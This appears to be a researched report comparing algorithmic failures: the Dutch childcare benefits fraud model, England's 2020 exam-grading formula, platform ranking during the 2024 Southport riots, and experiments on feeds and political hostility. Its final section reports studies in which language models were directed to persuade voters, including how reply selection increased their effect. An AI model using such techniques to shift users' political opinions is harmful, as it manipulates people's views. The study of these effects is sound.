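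In August 2017, the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 families whose benefits the agency had stopped as a group, and called their treatment disproportionately harsh. Ministers treated it as an isolated case that was already being put right. The Tweede Kamer's 2020 committee found that successive ministers had received warnings but linked each one to a particular incident, so none of them saw the extent of the problem.

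Oversight of the tax authority also failed. Administrative judges upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, although the law did not require it, and abandoned it only in October 2019. The tax authority told the data protection regulator in July 2017 that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks, but its benefits director admitted in April 2019 that the authority's answers had been incorrect or incomplete. The regulator's chair later complained that the tax authority had misled the investigation several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

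In November 2019, an advisory committee found "institutional bias" in the agency's treatment of the 232 families. The agency shut down the model for good in July 2020. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers under oath that November and, in its December report, called the affair an "unprecedented injustice". The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. On the same day it sent parliament its response, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), which included rules for paying victims a lump sum of €30,000.

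### A repair that became its own problem

The lump sum was supposed to be quick. By June 2021, about 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received at least €30,000. But many had lost far more, and working out how much meant reconstructing years of paperwork, often from incomplete files. Ministries did not cooperate well, and parliament kept changing what it wanted from the scheme.

Nearly 70,000 parents had applied for compensation by the deadline at the end of 2023, and officials have accepted more than half of them as victims. In March 2020 the government set aside about €500 million. By 2025 the expected cost was well over €5 billion, at least 200 times the €25 million that the extra checks were supposed to recover each year. Many families were still waiting for a full settlement in 2026, and the government hoped to finish by about the end of 2027.

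Money cannot repair all of the harm. Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025) examines the lasting effects on victims' children whom the authorities placed in care, including damaged relationships with their parents. The benefits scandal did not necessarily cause all of these placements, because families in poverty are more likely to face child protection measures anyway. But struggling families are also less able to cope with a large, unjustified debt.

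Such models remain controversial. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

### How England graded pupils without exams

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the British government cancelled that summer's exams. These included A-levels, which pupils in England usually take at 18 and which decide most university places. For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest.

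Teachers tend to grade optimistically. Their grades would have raised the share of A-level results at A or A*, the top two grades, from about 25% to about 38%. Ministers wanted to avoid this, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, adjusted the grades with a statistical model called the *standardisation model*. Ofqual's statisticians chose its formula themselves, rather than using machine learning to work out from examples which pupils deserved which grades.

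For all but small classes, the formula first decided how many of each grade a school would receive in a subject:

share of pupils with a grade = C + r(q − p)

Here C is the share of the school's recent pupils who got that grade in the subject. The other terms adjust for the new pupils' ability: q is the share of them predicted to get the grade, based on their earlier exam results and national patterns; p is the same prediction for the school's previous pupils; and r is the proportion of the new pupils whose earlier results are on record. The model then assigned the grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them.

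Sara, a hypothetical pupil, is ranked seventh in a biology class of 25, and her teachers expect her to get an A. In recent years, 20% of the school's biology pupils got an A or A*. Earlier results are available for 80% of Sara's class, and they predict that 35% will get an A or A*, compared with 30% for the school's previous pupils. The formula gives 20% + 0.8 × (35% − 30%) = 24%, which is six pupils, so Sara gets a B.

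If Sara had the same rank at a school where 40% of recent pupils got an A or A*, the formula would give 44%, or 11 pupils, and she would get an A. (This example leaves out some national adjustments that Ofqual made.) Her own work affected the result only through her rank. Under the same method, a pupil at the bottom of the class could fail simply because the school usually had one pupil who failed.

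Ofqual made an exception for small classes. When a school had few entries in a subject, Ofqual relied wholly or partly on the teachers' grades, because a few past results are a poor guide to how a few new pupils will do. This was statistically sensible, but private schools have more small classes. The share of grades at A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by about 2 points at comprehensives (non-selective state schools).

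The model's accuracy was also uncertain. Ofqual tested it on the 2019 results, but no teachers' rankings existed for that year, so it ranked pupils by their actual exam marks, which made the test easier than the real task. Members of Parliament warned in July that the system could be unfair to some groups and asked Ofqual to publish the details. Ofqual waited until results day, so early warnings had little effect in England too.

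### Four days in August

Pupils received their A-level grades on 13 August 2020. The model had lowered 39% of the teachers' grades, or about 280,000, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2%. Some pupils lost their university places that morning. Pupils protested in London and other cities, and lawyers prepared to sue.

Scotland had already set a precedent by reverting to teachers' grades a week after it published grades from a similar process on 4 August. English ministers at first tried to keep the model by promising that pupils could appeal on the basis of mock exams. Ofqual published the rules for these appeals on Saturday 15 August and suspended them within hours. On Monday 17 August, the government gave every pupil the teachers' grade, unless the model's grade was higher.

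It also dropped the model for GCSEs, the exams that pupils usually take at 16, three days before those results came out. This prevented the same mistake from happening again on a much larger scale.

The correction came too late for some pupils, who had to wait a year or go elsewhere because popular courses had already filled up. The teachers' grades were also unfair to pupils whose teachers had graded cautiously. But few pupils suffered lasting harm comparable to that of the Dutch affair.

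### Why one took days and the other took years

The number of grades the English model lowered in one morning was more than ten times the number of childcare applications the Dutch model selected in over six years. So the number of errors cannot explain why the Dutch affair did more damage. The Dutch errors were more serious, since a single one could cost a family a year's benefit, and they continued for much longer. The harm from each debt also grew over time, as families who could not pay fell behind on rent or lost their childcare and then their jobs.

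| | Netherlands | England |
|---|---|---|
| When people learned of the decision | One at a time, over years | All on one morning |
| Could outsiders see a pattern? | Rarely | Yes, from national statistics |
| People harmed | Mostly low-income families, many with migrant backgrounds | School-leavers across the country |
| Individual appeals | Available but little used | Mostly through schools, with narrow grounds |
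| Ready replacement | None in use | Teachers' grades |
| Direct cost of reversal to the state | Large refunds | Small |

Timing and visibility probably made the most difference. English pupils all opened their results on the same day and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. Anyone could read in the official statistics that the model had lowered 39% of grades. The Dutch model picked an average of about 325 childcare applications a month, and each family saw only its own letter. Many parents could not find out what they were supposed to have done wrong. People accused of fraud also have a reason to keep quiet. One claimant told the 2024 inquiry that most people around them still did not know.

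The way the Dutch pattern came to light supports this explanation. Nextens reports that the regulator investigated after complaints from a childminding agency in Eindhoven and a day-care centre in Almere. The day-care centre had noticed that half its parents had lost their benefits and that almost all of them had foreign backgrounds, a pattern no single parent could have seen from their own case.

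Ease of appeal explains less than one might expect. English pupils had very limited rights to appeal against the model, and the one new route they were offered lasted less than a day, but they won through public pressure. Dutch parents had formal rights, and those who used them often succeeded. In the sample of childcare files in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, 67 of the 600 people selected by the model objected or asked for a review, and 46 of them won. But a successful objection corrected only one file and left the rule in place for everyone else. Appeals would have helped more if someone had been responsible for counting the successful ones and asking why there were so many.

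The victims' political influence mattered too. Downgraded pupils in England lived in every constituency, many were about to vote for the first time, and their parents and head teachers could complain on their behalf. The Dutch victims were disproportionately poor, single and foreign, and people without Dutch citizenship cannot vote in national elections. Many were Dutch citizens, however, so lack of a vote is only part of the explanation.

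Hostility towards migrants and welfare claimants is harder to weigh, although it clearly affected the Dutch case. A single broadcast about Bulgarians hastened the launch of the model, civil servants called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest", and the 2024 inquiry found that politicians and journalists had intensified the pursuit of fraud. But the decision to leave out a hardship clause dates from 2004, and the recorded reason was efficiency. Hostility therefore probably influenced whom officials suspected, and how long everyone ignored the victims, more than how harsh the law was.

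From 2016, Australia's "robodebt" scheme crudely averaged welfare recipients' annual income and used the result to claim that they had been overpaid. It made unlawful demands on more than 400,000 people before the government stopped it in late 2019. Unlike the Dutch system, robodebt did not score people by citizenship, but it also sent debts to claimants one by one and made them prove that they did not owe the money. This suggests that suspicion of welfare claimants, combined with scattered decisions, can delay correction for years even without a focus on migrants.

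Another explanation is that England's mistake was easier to undo. Ministers already had the teachers' grades, so they could replace the model without designing anything and at little cost to the state. University deadlines also forced them to decide quickly. The Dutch government would have had to repay large sums, miss its own savings target and admit that the courts had been wrong. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered, since nearly all of them would have made correction easier in England. A better test would compare, within one agency, errors that reached people in one batch with errors that reached them one at a time.

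Trust between institutions may even have slowed the correction of the Dutch failure. Judges tended to accept the agency's position, and ministers accepted its reassurances. The Netherlands scores well on most surveys of trust, which is usually a sign of cohesion, but institutions also need to be somewhat suspicious of one another to correct each other's mistakes.

Political conflict at first delayed a remedy in the Netherlands, while in England it hastened one. Dutch parties competed to look tough on fraud, so for years no large party had much to gain from defending people accused of it. In England, the opposition, the government's own backbenchers and furious parents all had an interest in publicising the error, and ministers had an interest in ending the row. Political conflict began to help the Dutch victims too once the public sympathised with them. Pieter Omtzigt, an MP from a governing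 party, and Renske Leijten, an opposition MP, pursued the affair with journalists until the government could no longer treat it as a few isolated cases.

By then the political penalty was mild. The cabinet resigned two months before a scheduled election. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won it, and he stayed in office until 2024.

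## False rumours and the riots after the Southport murders, 2024

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, a seaside town near Liverpool. A false rumour spread online that he was a Muslim asylum seeker who had come to Britain by boat. People started the rumour, but automated systems on several platforms helped it spread. For about a week, crowds attacked mosques, police officers and hotels that housed asylum seekers. This public anger did far more harm than good, unlike the anger in August 2020 that pushed the British government to withdraw an algorithm's exam grades within days.

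### From the attack to the last riots

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, investigated the online side of the riots in *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025). The table combines the committee's account with others.

| Date | On the ground | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 29 July | The attack takes place shortly before noon | Within hours, posts call the killer a Muslim migrant and give him a false name, "Ali Al-Shakati" |
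| Tuesday 30 July | Police say the name is wrong. That evening, rioters in Southport attack a mosque and throw bricks at police | The name appears in X's trending topics and TikTok's suggested searches |
| Wednesday 31 July | Disorder reaches other places, including Manchester and Aldershot | Google stops placing advertisements on a site that published the name |
| Thursday 1 August | A judge lets the media name the real suspect, Axel Rudakubana, who was born in Cardiff | The false story keeps circulating |
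| 3–5 August | The worst violence, in many towns at once. In Rotherham, rioters attack a hotel with asylum seekers inside | Elon Musk, the owner of X, writes that "civil war is inevitable" |
| Wednesday 7 August | Thousands of counter-demonstrators turn out, and few rioters appear | A list of supposed targets, including immigration lawyers' offices, is circulating |

*An inspection of the police response to the public disorder*, by the police inspectorate for England and Wales (HMICFRS), records 1,804 arrests and 1,071 people charged by 22 January 2025. The youngest people arrested were 11, and one man convicted of assault was 81. Rioters injured about 300 police officers, some of whom needed hospital treatment. Police forces used about 40,000 officer-days on public order duty, roughly a year's work for 180 officers. Some forces were still investigating crimes from the riots many months later.

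Estimates of the rumour's audience vary widely. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cites an estimate that false or unfounded claims about the attacker received 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August. An impression is one appearance of a post on a screen, so one person can account for dozens, and many of the people who saw the posts were probably outside Britain. The committee also reports that the false name had a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people, about 25 times the British population. That figure is the sum of the follower counts of every account that used the name, whether or not those followers saw the posts.

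By one count, people saw the invented name about 420,000 times, while another count gives nearly 3 million impressions within an hour of one article about it. The figures can both be right only if they measure different things. Even the larger one is about 2% of the 155 million. The vaguer claim that the killer was a Muslim or a migrant spread much further than the name and was harder to disprove in a single sentence.

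### How the platforms spread it

X orders its main feed by engagement ranking, the same general method that Facebook used in Myanmar. Unusually, the company published part of the feed's code in March 2023, including the weight it gave to each kind of reaction. Amnesty International's *UK* (2025) analyses this code in light of the riots.

The system chose from up to about 1,500 posts for each user, some from accounts the user did not follow. It scored each post by weighting the chance of each reaction from the user: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the author would respond to. The weight was −74 for blocking or muting the author or asking to see less, and −369 for reporting the post. The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by about four for their followers and two for everyone else.

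The following example applies the weights to invented probabilities.

| Post and viewer | Like | Repost | Reply | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour, viewer who agrees with it | 2% | 1% | 3% | 0% | 0.425 |
| Rumour, viewer who objects to it | 2% | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.056 |
| Police correction, either viewer | 3% | 1% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.066 |

The rumour scores more than six times as high as the correction for the viewer who agrees with the rumour, almost entirely because of replies. The gap doubles for people who follow neither account if the rumour's author pays for a subscription and the correction's author does not.

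The penalty for reports is so large that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report is enough to put the rumour below the correction. Amnesty International objects that this safeguard relies on users and usually takes effect only after a post has gone viral. The penalty also depends on what each viewer is likely to do, so it can keep the rumour away from people who would report it and still leave it at the top of the feed for people who might act on it.

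Nobody outside X can say how closely this matches what happened in 2024. The code was 16 months old by then, and it did not include the trained model that predicts users' reactions or the filters that detect abusive posts. X did not answer Amnesty's questions about its ranking or its response to the riots.

Amnesty also looked at how far posts spread beyond their authors' followers. Stephen Yaxley-Lennon, a far-right activist known as Tommy Robinson, had about 900,000 followers on X, which had lifted its ban on him after Musk bought the company. His posts received over 580 million views in the two weeks after the attack. Of 292 posts and reposts on his account from 3 to 8 August, 15% received more than a million views each.

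This suggests that ranking helped, but reposts can also take a post far beyond its author's followers. Lucy Connolly, who had fewer than 9,000 followers, wrote a post urging people to set fire to hotels full of asylum seekers, and it received 310,000 views. According to the judge who sentenced her, users reposted it 940 times. An average of about 320 new views per repost would account for the total without any help from ranking. Connolly published the post at about 20:30 on the day of the murders, before the riots started, although Amnesty dates it to the middle of the riots. X decided that the post did not break the platform's rules. Connolly deleted it herself that night and later received a 31-month prison sentence.

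Trending lists and search suggestions are simpler than the ranking, but they may have mattered as much. A trending list shows phrases that people have suddenly begun to use, whether they are repeating a claim or denying it. Even posts saying that "Ali Al-Shakati" did not exist may therefore have helped the name to trend. Similarly, when people see a suggested name and search for it out of curiosity, their searches make the software suggest it to others. TikTok told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it removed the name from its suggestions the evening it appeared and from its search results the next day. It said it would have liked to act faster but had been concentrating on videos.

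Advertising gave some publishers a reason to publish stories before checking them. On the day of the attack, a website called Channel3Now, which presented itself as a news channel, combined the false name with extracts from real police statements. Automated exchanges sell advertising space on such sites in real time, so a site can earn money from a false story before any advertiser knows about it. The campaign group CheckMyAds judged it "likely" that Google's systems helped Channel3Now earn money this way. Google stopped the advertising two days after the attack and did not tell the committee how much it or Channel3Now had earned.

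The committee concluded that social media business models encourage the spread of dangerous content, but the sums it reports are modest. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, another campaign group, estimated that advertising around posts by several right-wing figures could have generated about £28,000 a day on X in the week after the attack. X, Meta and TikTok denied profiting from the riots. Money probably better explains why a site like Channel3Now exists than why a large platform was slow to remove particular posts.

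### The small part played by generative AI

Generative AI played a minor role. The clearest examples are two images on Meta's platforms, one of a giant in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing Muslim men and the other of Muslim men chasing a blonde toddler. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation, called both "likely AI-generated" and overruled Meta's initial decision to leave them up. AI-generated songs about the murders also circulated, but there is no good estimate of how many people heard them.

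One analyst thought Channel3Now was probably using AI to collect and combine material from other sites, which would explain how a false name appeared alongside real police statements. That is plausible, but a careless person could have made the same mistake.

The riots would probably have looked much the same without generative AI. The rumour consisted of a name and a claim about immigration, which anyone could type in a few seconds, and nobody had a real photograph of the suspect to compare with a fake. The committee was more worried about the next crisis. One witness told it that someone could build a system to write, test and improve false messages for as little as $400.

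### Why people rioted, and why there

The rumour's effect is hard to separate from that of the attack itself, because the rumour began within hours and the murder of three children would have caused intense anger without any false name. The committee comes close to treating the rumour's enormous audience as proof that it caused the riots, citing "overwhelming evidence" that online activity, including recommendation algorithms, played a key part. But much of that evidence concerns how many people saw the claims rather than what they did afterwards.

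The rioters' choice of targets is better evidence. Their first target, the day after the attack, was a mosque, although nothing true about the suspect connected him with one. Anger about the murders alone does not explain that choice. It must have come from the false story, existing hostility to Muslims, or most likely both.

The false story was available everywhere, so local conditions must also have affected where people rioted. England and Northern Ireland had the worst violence, while Scotland, where people used the same platforms, had no comparable riots. HMICFRS names deprivation, the economic downturn, migration policy and falling trust in the police among the main causes, and cites a magazine article that found a strong correlation between the affected areas and poverty.

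Poverty alone also doesn't fully explain the riots. Many poor towns stayed quiet, and a correlation based mainly on the places that rioted provides little information about them. Poverty also doesn't explain the choice of targets. In the English riots of 2011, which also affected many poor areas, people mostly looted shops and fought the police. The attacks on asylum hotels in 2024 point more specifically to hostility towards migrants, which was visible beforehand. A national police assessment from that spring noted significant activity around anti-immigration causes and hotels housing asylum seekers, but still graded the threat of violent disorder as "low".

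Politicians and journalists also blamed organised far-right groups. People did use Telegram and WhatsApp groups to arrange gatherings and encourage violence, but HMICFRS found no "conclusive or compelling evidence" that any particular group had planned and coordinated the disorder. Most of those involved lived locally, and many had no earlier convictions for similar offences. A few activists may have supplied times and places, while many more local people decided for themselves whether to come. Foreign involvement is less certain. The head of counter-terrorism policing said that foreign bots had "turbo-charged" the misinformation, while a BBC investigation found no evidence linking Channel3Now to the Russian state.

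In January 2025, the Children's Commissioner for England reported on interviews with children who took part in the riots. Many had joined on impulse, out of curiosity or excitement, or to get back at the police. The report concluded that the interviews did not support the view that online misinformation or racism had drawn them in. However, children made up only 8% of those arrested, and someone in trouble with the police has a reason to play down racism. The rumour could also have led to the children's involvement indirectly, by drawing in the people who started the crowds they joined.

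A proper test of the online explanation would compare towns with similar poverty, policing and numbers of asylum seekers in hotels, but different levels of social media use before the attack. If the towns with heavier use had more riots, the explanation would be much stronger. Researchers made this kind of comparison for attacks on refugees in Germany. It would be harder here because the riots lasted only about a week and people travelled to some of them from nearby towns.

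### The information gap

Public officials may have given the rumour room to grow. The Home Affairs Committee's *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025) concluded that the lack of official information had left a vacuum that misinformation filled. People often blame this on contempt of court, the body of law that stops anyone from publishing material that could seriously prejudice a trial. That is only partly right, because three kinds of information were missing for three different reasons:

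- The suspect's name, because he was under 18 and a separate law protects children's identities.
- His previous conviction and his referrals to Prevent, the government's counter-extremism programme, because of the contempt rules.
- His religious background, which Merseyside Police and prosecutors considered releasing because of hate crimes against Muslims, but in the end did not.

The police quickly corrected the most important errors, announcing that the name was wrong and that the suspect was born in Britain, but rioting started anyway. His real name became public on 1 August, yet the worst violence came two to four days later. The lack of information probably helped the rumour at first, but providing the facts did not stop the riots. By then people were also angry about immigration in general, and some saw the fact that Rudakubana's parents had come from Rwanda as reason enough to riot.

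Some suspicion of the authorities turned out to be justified. A public inquiry into the murders published its first findings in April 2026. In *The Southport Inquiry*, the Home Secretary, Mahmood, told MPs that the inquiry had exposed "a series of tragic failures". According to Serjeants' Inn, a barristers' chambers whose members represented Merseyside Police, the inquiry examined how local services and agencies had dealt with the killer before the attack and made 67 recommendations. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 13th April 2026* (2026) reproduces the statement that set out the inquiry's remit. The remit does not cover the riots, and the second phase deals with preventing extreme violence by individuals fixated on it, so the inquiry does not settle the dispute over what caused the riots.

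### What ended the riots

The violence faded around the time the police response became national. For the first few days, each force relied mostly on itself and its neighbours. On 5 August police chiefs decided to move trained officers around the whole country, and by 7 August they were actively managing these moves. The number of public order officers on duty peaked at 6,675 on 10 August, after the worst of the violence had passed.

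The courts also moved unusually fast. Some sat for longer hours and at weekends, and the first rioters received prison sentences on 7 August. One man went to prison two days after posting online. HMICFRS says that these prosecutions "undoubtedly had a deterrent effect". That is likely, but its evidence comes mostly from the timing and from interviews with police and their partners, who had reason to judge their own work favourably.

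Counter-demonstrations could also explain why the riots subsided, because they peaked on 7 August, the same day as the first prison sentences. Thousands of people gathered that day near places on a list of supposed targets, and in most places hardly any rioters arrived. The crowds may have deterred them, or they may have stayed at home for fear of prison. Some of the listed targets may also have been empty threats. Whatever the reason, online calls to gather continued but no longer produced large violent crowds.

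Ordinary cooperation helped to limit the damage. The morning after the first riot, residents and tradespeople in Southport cleared the streets and rebuilt the mosque's wall. HMICFRS reviewed police forces that had dealt with disorder before 2024 and had since improved their neighbourhood policing and collection of local information. Senior officers in those forces believed these changes had helped them prevent serious disorder. Nobody has compared them with similar forces that made no such changes, but their view is consistent with the differences between towns.

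Political confrontation risked undermining the police response. Musk and others accused the police of treating white rioters more harshly than other groups, and one of Musk's posts about this had 68 million views by July 2025. The BBC's *MPs reject two-tier policing claims in 2024 riots* reports that the Home Affairs Committee found no evidence for the accusation and judged the policing response "entirely appropriate". If more people had believed the accusation, arrests might have brought larger crowds onto the streets instead of clearing them.

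The platforms' own efforts were probably less important. Meta removed almost 39,000 posts, but did not formally treat the riots as a crisis until 5 August, a week after the murders. X relied partly on Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate checked 1,060 posts from five prominent accounts that had posted false or hateful claims, and found a note on only 0.1% of them, or about one post.

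### Would the new rules have helped?

Parliament had passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, but Ofcom, the communications regulator, could not enforce the Act's main duties on illegal content until March 2025. These duties require platforms to assess the risk of illegal material and remove it when they learn of it. They would have applied to Connolly's post but not to most of the rumour, because it is generally legal to repeat something false. The Act also makes it an offence to send false information, but only if the sender knows it is false and intends to cause harm, so people who believed the story and passed it on did not commit this offence.

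Meta, TikTok and X couldn't tell the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee how the Online Safety Act would have changed their response. The minister responsible for online safety said it would have made a "material" difference, because Ofcom could have insisted that illegal posts be removed. But the inspectorate HMICFRS expects the Act to have little or no effect while a riot is developing, because neither Ofcom nor the police can remove posts themselves, and a post can cause harm almost as soon as it is published.

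The committee wanted platforms to reduce the reach of claims that fact-checkers had found false, without deleting them. This would address the ranking directly, but it still depends on fact-checkers working faster than a rumour spreads. More simply, platforms could keep the names of alleged suspects out of trending lists and search suggestions until the police confirm them. This would not restrict anyone's speech or require platforms to decide what is true.

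The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also recommended new rules for generative AI and a regulator for the sale of online advertisements. It published replies from the government and Ofcom in October 2025. The replies evidently did not satisfy MPs, because *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (May 2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes MPs renewing their calls for reform and the government resisting them.

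Police practice has changed more visibly. In May 2025 a man drove a car into crowds at Liverpool Football Club's victory parade, and Merseyside Police announced within hours that they had arrested a 53-year-old white British man. No riots followed. In August 2025, national guidance encouraged forces to consider releasing a suspect's ethnicity and nationality in serious cases. Liverpool was an easy test of this approach, because people who were angry about immigration could not use a white British suspect to support their cause. If a suspect really were an asylum seeker, a prompt announcement might stop false rumours but still lead to an attack on a hotel.

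## How much feeds and chatbots change votes and political hostility

The 155 million impressions of false claims about the Southport killer show how widely the claims spread, but not how they affected the people who saw them. Experiments can measure such effects by randomly assigning people to different feeds or conversations and comparing their opinions afterwards. Since 2020, researchers have run these experiments on well over 100,000 people, mostly in the United States and Britain. The experiments test whether AI makes people more hostile to the other political side or changes how they vote, which the models of mutual reinforcement largely assume.

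### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest feed experiments took place around the 2020 American presidential election. University researchers designed them with Meta, which owns both platforms and altered the accounts of users who had agreed to take part. Two of the studies in the table were published in 2023 and the deactivation study in 2024.

| Change | Users in the study | Duration | Effect on dislike of the other party |
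|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed instead of a ranked one | 23,391 on Facebook, 21,373 on Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| About a third less content from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | None detected |
| No access to the account | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | 6 weeks | Close to zero |

A team led by the political scientist Andrew Guess tested the chronological feed. People who were given it spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook users also saw fewer uncivil posts. The feed hardly changed people's political attitudes. Brendan Nyhan's team reduced like-minded content and found no measurable effect on eight outcomes it had chosen in advance, including belief in false claims. The economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues found that leaving Facebook may have slightly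 reduced votes for Donald Trump, but the result did not meet the standard of evidence they had set beforehand.

In 2024 a group including Chhandak Bagchi and Przemyslaw Grabowicz pointed out in *Science* that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the 2020 election to suppress misinformation. The ranked feed in the experiment therefore contained less misinformation than usual, so the comparison could understate the normal effect of ranking. Most participants had also used the platforms for years, and by September 2020 few Americans were still making up their minds about Trump.

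In an earlier study, Allcott and other colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The users' views on policy became less polarised, but their dislike of the other party did not change significantly. The 2020 results are good evidence that a few months with a different feed did little to change hostility that autumn, but much weaker evidence that Facebook's ranking has always been harmless.

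### Removing hostile posts from X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) changed only how many hostile political posts people saw, whereas changing the whole ranking alters many things at once. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed on X, and a language model checked every political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile, and they made up about a third of the political content and 10.6% of everything participants saw.

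In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans took part. For the first three days, the extension didn't change anyone's feed. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added about 11 a day for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. The experiment that pushed posts down had 727 participants, and the one that added them had 529.

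Afterwards, people rated their warmth towards the other party's supporters from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 points colder. While people were scrolling, anger also fell by about 5 points out of 100 in the first group and rose by about 5 in the second, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

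The estimates are imprecise, and the effect of removing posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Two degrees is a small change on a 100-degree scale, but Piccardi and colleagues equate it with about three years of growing polarisation. That roughly matches the main American survey, in which ratings of political opponents fell from 31 in 2016 to 26 in 2024. They surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. It can't keep growing at two degrees a week, because ratings would reach the top of the scale within a year.

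Demoting hostile posts did not significantly reduce how much people used X or how often they reposted. This suggests that a platform could demote such posts without losing much engagement, though a larger study might have found a small drop.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the ranking X actually used, without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some users therefore had to switch from the ranked feed to the chronological one, and others had to switch the other way.

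Among the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Of those who switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also more likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively (40.9% compared with 33.4%). An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, a small but noticeable shift.

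Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the 3,759 people who had started with it on. Switching it either on or off had an estimated effect of almost exactly zero on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation.

The accounts people followed may explain why switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. It promoted activists on both sides, but only conservative ones gained followers among the people who had switched it on. Those people's chronological feeds later contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, so turning the algorithm off does not restore the feed someone would have had without it. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose a chronological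 feed may instead differ in ways that make them react more strongly to the algorithm.

### Why the feed experiments disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different changes to the feed. Meta's experiment only switched the algorithm off, and if Gauthier and colleagues had done only that, they would also have reported no political effect. The studies also measured different outcomes, and views about a recent news event are probably easier to change than feelings about a party that someone has disliked for decades.

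One experiment on X found that hostile posts changed political hostility, while the other found no effect from the platform's whole algorithm. This difference is harder to explain, but the likely reason is that the algorithm changed the number of hostile posts much less. In the first experiment, Piccardi and colleagues removed almost 10 hostile posts from every 100 that people saw. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, the algorithm added about 4 political posts per 100. If a third of those were hostile, as in the first experiment, the algorithm added about 1.3 hostile posts per 100. A proportional effect would be about 0.3 degrees, probably too small for the experiment to detect. Even if all 4 were hostile, the effect would be only about 0.8 degrees.

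This rough calculation suggests that hostile posts make people more hostile, but that most of those posts would reach users even without ranking, through accounts the users already follow. If so, removing the posts could reduce hostility more than ending the ranking. But the two studies took place a year apart, and X may have changed its ranking in between.

All these experiments also miss a potentially large effect of ranking on what people post, because they change only what a few thousand users see. If ranking rewards anger, politicians and publishers may write angrier posts, which also reach people with chronological feeds and spread offline to people who have left the platform. Comparing groups of users in the same country cannot detect this change because it affects both groups.

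### How far chatbots can move opinions

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among existing posts, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. The largest study of this is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Conversations averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

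The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by nearly 12 points. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Training a model with ten times as much computing power increased its persuasive effect by only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by more than that, because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. A small open model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o, when another model chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Developers without the largest models can therefore also build persuasive AI. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

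*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion during real election campaigns by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants), chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

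These effects are larger than those of typical political advertisements. The American effect was smaller, perhaps because voters had long known Trump and had firmly chosen sides. If so, affective polarisation partly protects people from this kind of persuasion, though it may worsen other AI harms.

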